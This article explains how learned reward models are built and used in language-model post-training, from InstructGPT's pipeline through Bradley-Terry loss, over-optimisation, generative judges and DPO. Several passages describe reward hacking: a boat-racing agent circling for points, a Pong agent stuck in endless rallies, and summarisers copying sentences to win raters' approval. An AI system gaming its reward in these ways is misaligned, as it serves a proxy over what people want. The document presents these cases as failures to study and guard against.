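# Learned reward models in language-model post-training: why they are central and where they mislead

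## Background: training a language model after pretraining

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt (the text a user types to a language model) and one possible answer, and returns a number estimating how much people would like that answer. Developers fit the network to people's judgements, then train the language model to write answers that get high numbers. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is part of post-training, the work that turns a raw predictor of text into a usable assistant. Most of the difficulties with reward models arise because the number used as the training goal is only an estimate.

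### From predicting text to earning a score

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, based on the tokens so far. It writes an answer by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and adding it to the end. Pretraining adjusts the model on an enormous body of text so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model predicts web pages well but is not yet a good assistant. It may well continue an exam question with another exam question, since that is what exam papers look like. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

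Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training method as pretraining, but on good answers that people have written to some thousands of prompts. The model quickly learns the format and manner of an assistant this way, but good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

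Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers instead of prewritten ones. Each answer receives a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The language model being trained is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over all the answers it might give to a prompt.

Older reinforcement learning mostly dealt with games and robots. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several ways the language-model version differs. The policy starts as a capable pretrained model instead of a random network. An episode is usually one prompt and one complete answer, with one reward at the end. The reward comes from a network that the developers trained, whereas a game supplies its own score.

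### The three steps

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3, is the standard example. They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The first step is to collect comparisons, which are judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, so a contractor could produce many comparisons after reading a prompt once. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

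The second step is to fit the reward model. It usually starts as the fine-tuned language model, with the final layer that produces token probabilities replaced by one that produces a single number, the score. Training then pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected answer's, using the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer.

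The third step trains the policy to get higher scores from the reward model. InstructGPT's policy wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm used the scores to adjust the policy in small increments. Human judgements enter this step only through the reward model.

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

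Developers have since added a good deal to these steps. According to Lambert, leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, often including long stretches on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by, for example, checking a mathematical answer. Developers still use learned reward models as well. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a well-documented reasoning model, combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on general preferences.

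### What the training maximises

The policy does not simply chase the highest score. RLHF normally maximises this quantity, averaged over prompts:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The first term is the average score of the policy's current answers. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, as measured by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. To calculate this divergence, we divide each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's own answers. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat, so a large β keeps the policy close to where it started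 and a small β lets it move further for a higher score.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to penalize the policy for moving away from its starting model. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. In an early experiment without the penalty, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a small model to continue passages from novels, with a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. One continuation began, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

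The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive and which Ziegler and colleagues had already used. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference policy, r is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take each answer's old probability, multiply it by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and rescale. The proof is short. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. The policy has no influence on the first part. The second part is a divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum is at π* itself.

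Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β = 1, the first answer's weight stays at 0.9 and the second's becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.74. After rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, the second answer has a probability of about 0.45. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55, and the second answer's probability rises to about 0.86.

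| Policy | Probability of second answer | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Always the second answer | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

In the last row, the model always gives the second answer. It receives the full reward of 2, but at β = 1 the penalty is 2.30, so the total is −0.30. This is worse than the 0.20 it gets without training. The optimum at β = 1 is about 0.49.

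Reinforcement learning is still needed because the formula is hard to use directly: Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum for their small model by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them, but only for policies that had not moved far from the reference. PPO approaches the optimum by trial and error. After two million continuations, their policies still fell clearly short of the estimated optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore describes the policy that training moves toward, which a given model may not have reached.

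### Robots, games and then text

The method in its modern form comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint OpenAI and DeepMind project that did not involve language. They wanted to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Having a person score everything the agent did would have been impractical, because these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the network's predictions.

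On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 such choices nearly matched training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, the results with 5,500 choices were more mixed, though the agents improved substantially on most of the games. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

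Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models two years later. They used GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, and asked contractors to pick the best of four continuations of a text. Changing the model's style took very little data. With 5,000 choices, contractors preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description. The cheerful model also beat one trained on the ready-made review classifier in 77% of cases, which is decent evidence that asking people was worthwhile. Summarising articles and Reddit posts needed 60,000 choices and worked less well.

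An accident in the same project illustrates the method well. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the text that contractors liked least. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping it close to natural language. The researchers had told contractors to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon produced only those, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

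The flipped sign was the only error. The contractors' judgements were usable, the reward model had learned from them what people found offensive, and the optimiser worked correctly. In terms of the formula, the error multiplied each answer's old probability by exp(−r/β) instead of exp(r/β). Nothing else in the procedure could detect this, because RLHF trains the policy to raise its score, and the only counterweight is a penalty for distance from the old model, which doesn't measure quality.

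### Two ways for the score to be wrong

Two terms help describe errors subtler than a flipped sign. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which training directly increases. The gold reward is a stand-in that experiments often use for what people actually want, which is harder to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), for example, used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second, proxy model on its labels, so that both scores could be tracked during training.

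The proxy can depart from what people want through misspecification, which occurs when the comparisons, or the assumptions used to fit them, fail to capture what people want. In Ziegler's summarization experiments, for example, the trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Contractors preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers disagreed. In the blog post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), they judged the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They thought the contractors wanted to work fast and relied on copying as a quick way to check accuracy. The copied summaries were mostly accurate. In a sample of 30 from each source, the researchers found 26 of the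 Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. The reward model appears to have learned the contractors' preferences correctly, so more comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced its preference for copying.

The proxy may instead be nearly right on ordinary answers but wrong on the answers that optimisation favours. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a rising proxy reward still brings better answers. Christiano and colleagues saw an early example of a related problem in the game Pong. In one test, they collected comparisons only at the start of training and never updated the reward model with later play. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and settled into endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A program with access to the game's true score, rather than a person, made all the comparisons, so the labels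 were correct. But they came from early play, and the reward model had captured only part of what mattered.

The formula for the optimum shows that an error on very rare answers can be enough for this to happen. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain type of defective answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 while scoring every ordinary answer about 0. The optimal policy produces the defective answer about 2% of the time at β = 1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.5. A comparison dataset on the scale of InstructGPT's, with at most nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, would probably contain no example of the defective answer, so nothing in it would reveal the error.

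In practice the two kinds of error occur together, and fixing one can make the other worse. Ziegler and colleagues knew that their reward model might fail on text unlike its training data, so for the summaries they kept collecting new comparisons of the policy's outputs as the policy changed. This helped with the summaries, but the fast turnaround made it harder to check the contractors' work, and they concluded that this was why they missed the preference for copying.

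## How people's comparisons become a score

Both kinds of error can enter at any step between a rater's choice and the network's weights, so this section follows one comparison from start to finish.

### What the rater does

PRISM, a public collection of people's judgements on answers from 21 language models, includes a question about who is president of South Africa. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then warned that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Liu, Shi and Sun use this record as the running example in their survey, and it is a good one because it contains only a prompt, two answers and a choice. The rater may have wanted the right name, a full sentence or a bit of caution, but the reward model is trained on the choice without the reason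 for it.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a more elaborate procedure that they used to build an open dataset at the chipmaker Nvidia. Raters saw a conversation and two answers from different models, and chose one of six options ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie. They then wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. They could search the web but could not use language models. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three verdicts closest to each other, discarded pairs on which even those three disagreed strongly, and averaged the three verdicts for each remaining pair. This left 40,476 pairs.

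Asking raters to choose between two answers, instead of marking each out of ten, removes a large source of noise. Raters differ in how strict they are, so one person's 6 may be another's 8. When the same person judges both answers, the strictness cancels. HelpSteer3 gives some idea of how strong such habits are, because its raters also reported how much better the preferred answer was. Raters hired through Scale AI tended to call it "better", while those hired through Translated more often chose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the two contractors train raters differently, though Translated's raters may also have had easier prompts.

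Developers can also split a ranking of several answers into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, but these carry less information than 36 independent comparisons, because nine answers can be ordered in only 362,880 ways, whereas 36 independent choices could come out in about 69 billion. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, each answer appeared in as many as eight separate updates. After a single pass the reward model had overfitted, meaning it had learned its training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. This also took less computation, because the network had to score each answer only once.

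Raters often disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A second group, whose judgements the researchers did not use for training, agreed on 77.3%. One remedy is to collect several judgements of each pair. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had at least three experts judge each of more than 5,000 pairs of long research reports and kept the majority's choice. HelpSteer3's agreement statistic looks much better than InstructGPT's, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues calculated it after removing outliers and contested pairs.

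People sometimes change their answer when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and made the same choice in 68% of them. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some disagreement between raters comes from inconsistency rather than differences in taste.

Disagreement among raters limits how accurately any reward model can predict their choices. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose comparisons were in the training data, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. That is about as well as one rater would predict another's choices.

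### From text to one number

A language model processes text from left to right, and at each token it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises the text so far. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries. The model's output layer turns this list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to give the reward.

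A reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the last token of the answer, because only that state covers the whole prompt and answer. The new layer that turns this state into a score has only a few thousand weights, so nearly everything the reward model can detect in a text comes from pretraining. Training on comparisons then adjusts all the weights, old and new.

The reward model can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters for every policy, including the one with 175 billion. This saved computing power, and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

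### The loss, with a worked example

To learn from a comparison, the network needs a rule connecting two scores to one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, derives the form that reward models use. Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by A's strength gives

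P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose a partly trained network gives the Ramaphosa answer a reward of 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer is σ(1), or 0.73. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks the Zuma answer, perhaps because it is shorter, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31.

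The gradient gives the direction and size of the correction. Let P be the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice. The correction raises the reward of the answer the rater chose in proportion to 1 − P and lowers the rejected answer's reward by the same amount. With an illustrative step size of 0.5, a rater who agrees with the network moves the rewards from 1.2 and 0.2 to about 1.33 and 0.07, and the predicted preference for the first answer rises from 0.73 to 0.78. A rater who disagrees has a much bigger effect, moving the rewards to about 0.83 and 0.57 and lowering the prediction to 0.57.

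| Reward gap | Predicted preference | Loss if the rater agrees | Push if the rater agrees | Loss if the rater disagrees | Push if the rater disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

If many raters judge the same pair and 73% of them choose the Ramaphosa answer, the opposing pushes cancel at a gap of 1. (The 73% is the share of raters who choose one answer, not how often two raters agree.) If every rater chooses the same answer, the pushes shrink as the gap grows but never reach zero, so the gap keeps growing as long as training continues. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

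Training can change the two rewards only by changing weights that all answers share. In the last layer, the correction is proportional to the difference between the two answers' hidden states. Features the answers have in common therefore cancel, while those stronger in the preferred answer gain weight, whether or not they were the rater's reason for choosing it. In the South African example, these features include the correct name, the greater length and the advice to check a source. Training can separate them only by using other comparisons, such as ones in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one.

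The network learns little from pairs with an obvious winner, as the table's bottom row shows. Lv and colleagues gave this as their reason for not pairing strong reports with weak ones. But raters are least reliable on close pairs.

Most developers reduce a graded verdict like "much better" to a choice of one response over the other, though some have tried to use the strength of the preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap inside the loss, so that stronger preferences required a wider gap. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Wang, Zeng and colleagues instead scale the loss by the strength of the preference, a method that earlier work at Nvidia had found better than either a margin or the plain loss.

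### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the rater's choice as well as 1.2 and 0.2. We can therefore add any constant to the rewards of all the answers to one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, without changing the loss. In statistical terms, Liu, Shi and Sun write, the data identify differences in reward, and anyone using the model should either fix a reference point by convention or interpret the model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

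If an answer about South African politics scores 3 and a poem scores 1, the first is not necessarily better. The network's scores for each prompt have some overall level, but no comparison tested that level. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's output so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. This moves every score by the same amount and leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

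Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does little harm in reinforcement learning. In the formula for the optimal policy, the constant multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so it cancels. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts their average reward, which removes the constant, then divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. The constant does matter when someone compares raw scores across prompts, for example by keeping every training example that scores above 2.

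### What the fit takes for granted

Fitting scores in this way assumes that one number can capture everything people like about an answer. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1, so A leads C by about 2 and should beat it 88% of the time. Real choices may not follow this pattern. Someone might prefer a short answer to a thorough one, the thorough one to a funny one, and the funny one to the short one. No three scores can reproduce that cycle, so the fitted scores can only approximate these preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a single score may be too restrictive, and describe newer methods that work with the probability of being preferred, without an underlying score.

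The number is also supposed to be the same for every rater. Liu, Shi and Sun object that raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring this can bias the rewards. A common fix gives each rater a reliability, β, which multiplies the reward gap (this β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty). At a gap of 1, a rater with β = 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 only 62%. But under this fix, all raters still share the same ranking of answers and differ only in how reliably they follow it. Each rater also has a single reliability for every subject, though someone may judge recipes well and statistics badly. Liu, Shi and Sun think the harder problem is deciding whether to estimate an average taste, a group's taste or an individual's.

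The fit also assumes that the noise in a choice depends only on the reward gap. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives some evidence for this, since raters repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. But choices can also be noisy because the answers are hard to judge. If half the raters miss a fatal error in one of two long proofs, the votes can come out fairly even, and the fitted rewards will then be close even though the flawed proof is worthless. A small reward gap can mean that the answers are about equally good or that people couldn't tell which was better, and the fit treats the two cases alike. Some of the work that Liu, Shi and Sun review lets a rater's reliability vary with the type of prompt, which would help if the type predicts how hard the comparison is.

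Finally, the loss adds up comparisons as if each were an independent draw. Comparisons from one ranking are not independent, as the overfitting in InstructGPT showed. Liu, Shi and Sun discuss dependence mainly as a problem for estimating uncertainty. Classical theory gives confidence intervals for Bradley-Terry scores when a fixed set of items, such as chess players, is compared repeatedly. But a reward model scores newly written answers, and researchers often choose which comparisons to collect based on earlier results. Liu, Shi and Sun consider valid confidence intervals under these conditions a largely open problem. A more practical worry is that, unlike independent mistakes, mistakes that raters share do not average out as data accumulate. One such mistake was the contractors' preference for copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments.

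### Reward models that write before they judge

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and gives its judgement in words. Its input contains instructions for judging, the user's prompt and two answers labelled A and B. The model writes an analysis of the answers, then a verdict, usually the single token "A" or "B". Developers can train it with ordinary next-token prediction, raising the probability of the verdict that matches the human choice. If the raters explained their choices, their explanations can serve as examples of the analysis. Other developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its verdict matches the human one.

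Generative models outperformed scoring models in newer tests, although Lambert's chapter says they tend to trail on benchmarks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained both kinds on HelpSteer3 and tested whether they could pick the correct answer over a flawed one. On RM-Bench, where the flaw may be a single word, the best generative model reached 84.2% and the best scoring model 82.4%. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the figures were 75.1% and 73.7%. Averaging 32 separate judgements raised the generative results to 85.5% and 78.6%. The two kinds started from different base models, so the format may not explain the whole difference. A single generative judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation as a score, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues consider a serious obstacle to using generative models in reinforcement learning.

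Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, but a generative reward model outputs its verdict as a letter. To convert the verdict into a number, the policy usually first writes a reference answer by choosing the most probable token at each step. The reward model then compares each sampled answer with this reference, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the token that marks the sampled answer as better.

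By the time the model has written its analysis, however, the verdict is nearly settled. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined this in a related model that they had trained on HelpSteer3 and that grades one answer at a time. About 42% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9, with only 12% in between. Such a reward is close to a yes or no, so it barely distinguishes a slightly better answer from a much better one.

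### Rewards from rankings

In August 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues proposed using the generative model only to compare answers, which it does well. Their method, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), has two versions. In the first, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, the generative model judges all 28 pairs, and each answer's reward is its number of wins multiplied by 0.1. In the second, the generative model compares each of the eight answers with eight fixed answers, called anchors, which a reference policy wrote before training began. The reward is again the number of wins. Either version can repeat each judgement eight times and take the majority verdict.

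Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A scoring model cannot produce a cycle because its scores always put the responses in order. When it uses repeated votes, the first version of RRC removes cycles by keeping the most lopsided results and dropping those that contradict them. Removing this step lowered scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, by 0.6 points with the smaller reward model and 1.9 with the larger.

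The study compared these methods with a scoring model trained on the same 40,500 HelpSteer3 comparisons. The table gives results for reward models with 8 billion parameters and a Llama policy of the same size that reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval 2 is the percentage of 805 prompts on which an AI judge prefers the policy's answer to GPT-4's, adjusted for length. WildBench scores answers to real users' requests out of 100, and MATH-500 is the percentage of math problems solved.

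| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Scoring model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Generative model, verdict probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Generative model, wins against each other | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Generative model, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
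| Generative model, wins against anchors, majority of eight | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

The generative model was clearly better than the scoring model at ranking answers, but turning its verdicts into probabilities lost most of that advantage. This method gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and did slightly worse on the other two tests, while counting wins did better on all three. Extra computation does not seem to explain the difference. With smaller reward models and an equal number of judgements, a majority vote over verdict probabilities reached 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4 and 35.8 for the two versions of RRC.

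The comparison with the scoring model is imperfect because both models learned from the same choices, but only the generative one also saw the raters' written explanations. The study also didn't test ranking the eight answers by the scoring model's rewards and training on those ranks, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from ranking and how much from the generative model. With 805 prompts, each AlpacaEval 2 result has a standard error of somewhat under 2 points from chance alone. The gap between the top and bottom generative rows is probably real, but the gap between the two versions of RRC may not be.

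The shorter training time in the table is also a little puzzling. Wang, Zhu and colleagues present anchors as a way to reduce the number of comparisons, but comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 judgements, while comparing the answers with each other takes 28. Anchors require fewer judgements only when there are fewer than half as many anchors as answers, so the number of judgements cannot explain the shorter time.

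They also argue that win counts reflect how much better one answer is than another. This is plausible for the anchors, since a much better answer should beat more of them. But when eight answers are compared with each other and the results form a consistent order, the counts are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, whether the answers are nearly identical or very different. The policy then gets an equally strong push in both cases.

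## Why training relies on a learned score, and what competes with it

A reward model is expensive to build, and even one that has correctly learned raters' preferences can push training in the wrong direction, as the copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments show. Developers accepted these drawbacks because they had no better way to score open-ended answers. They now have several alternatives, and at least one large developer no longer trains the kind of reward model that InstructGPT used.

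### Rewards written by hand

The simplest alternative is to write the reward as a program. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how this went wrong in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progress around it. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

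DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a case of reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards along the way so that an agent learns a distant goal faster. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour earns the most unless they are designed in a particular way. If the boat gained points for moving toward the finish and lost the same number for moving away, a full circle would earn nothing. But the targets keep reappearing and the boat loses no points for circling back to them, so each circle adds to its score.

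A better formula was available for the boat race, since a program can easily check whether a boat has finished. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether an email is tactful or an explanation is clear, and the substitutes researchers have tried are crude. ROUGE, long a standard automatic score for summaries, measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained only on examples. On summaries from models trained with human feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance, while the paper's reward models still agreed with raters 62% of the time. As the researchers generated more summaries of each post and kept only the highest-scoring one, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than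 with a reward model.

In its post on the boat race, OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy and guessed that a very small amount might have stopped the boat from circling. It also warned that using a neural network to infer the reward from many similar games could produce "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal.

### Why people judge and a network scores

Good examples are expensive to write, and training on examples has other weaknesses. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example text token by token. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate poor examples along with good ones. A rater comparing summaries can reject one for an invented fact and ignore a different synonym. Training on comparisons can also make the model better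 than its examples, because someone who couldn't write an excellent summary may still recognise one.

Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to have the largest advantage over written examples where good examples take great skill or a lot of time to write. But they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality examples, so their experiment doesn't show how much better comparisons are for the same money. The argument also assumes that people can tell which answer is better, and Stiennon and colleagues leave tasks where this is difficult to future work.

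Even where judging is easy, reinforcement learning needs scores much faster than people can supply them. Ouyang and colleagues trained each InstructGPT policy on 256,000 answers in batches of 512, adjusting the policy after every batch. Without a reward model, raters would have had to score each of the about 500 batches before the policy could write the next. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on 61,440 of its own answers in 3.3 hours. A person who spent one minute scoring each answer would need about 1,024 hours, or six months of full-time work.

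A reward model makes this possible by reusing a limited number of human judgements. Yin and colleagues downloaded a public reward model and used it in repeated runs, without collecting any comparisons themselves. This saves human effort only if the model's scores are accurate on answers that no person has judged, which is a strong assumption.

Once developers have a reward model, they also use it for other purposes. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to decide which version of the supervised model to keep, because its scores predicted human preferences better than the usual measure of fit to the examples did. Two of them also held a contest to write the best instructions for the original GPT-3, and used the reward model to pick the winner.

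### The founding experiments

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI produced the first strong evidence that training against a learned reward model could beat ordinary supervised training on a language task. They took 123,169 Reddit posts to which the posters had added short summaries, and first trained models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on those summaries. Raters then compared pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model on 64,832 of these comparisons. Finally, they used PPO to train the policy on a million of its own summaries, scored by the reward model.

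The team knew about the copying problem in Ziegler and colleagues' work and changed how they collected judgements. Raters worked through large batches instead of labelling while the policy trained, which gave the researchers time to check the raters' work. Before seeing the post or comparing the two summaries, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities they would otherwise have missed. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

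Raters preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on the authors' summaries. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the model trained on feedback and the one trained on examples. With an adjustment for length, the larger feedback model's summaries were still preferred to the authors' about 65% of the time. The models also summarised news articles well without any training on news, so they had probably learned something more general than how to please Reddit readers.

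InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. Its best-known result is that people preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is a little misleading as evidence for reward models, because InstructGPT had also learned from human-written examples and GPT-3 had not. In a better test, against a model fine-tuned only on those examples, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should use only the text in the prompt.

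Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks with instructions attached. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of cases and to the T0 model in 79%. Ouyang and colleagues think one reason is that researchers design such tasks to be easy to score automatically, while customers mostly want other things. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Those figures describe people experimenting with an early OpenAI model, well before coding assistants became common, so the share of prompts with automatically checkable answers is probably higher today.

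### DPO: the same comparisons without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on human comparisons. It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the best possible policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around, to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

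r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still impractical to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a comparison. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

Everything on the right is easy to compute, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the network's score replaced by β log(π/π_ref), which Rafailov and colleagues call the policy's implicit reward.

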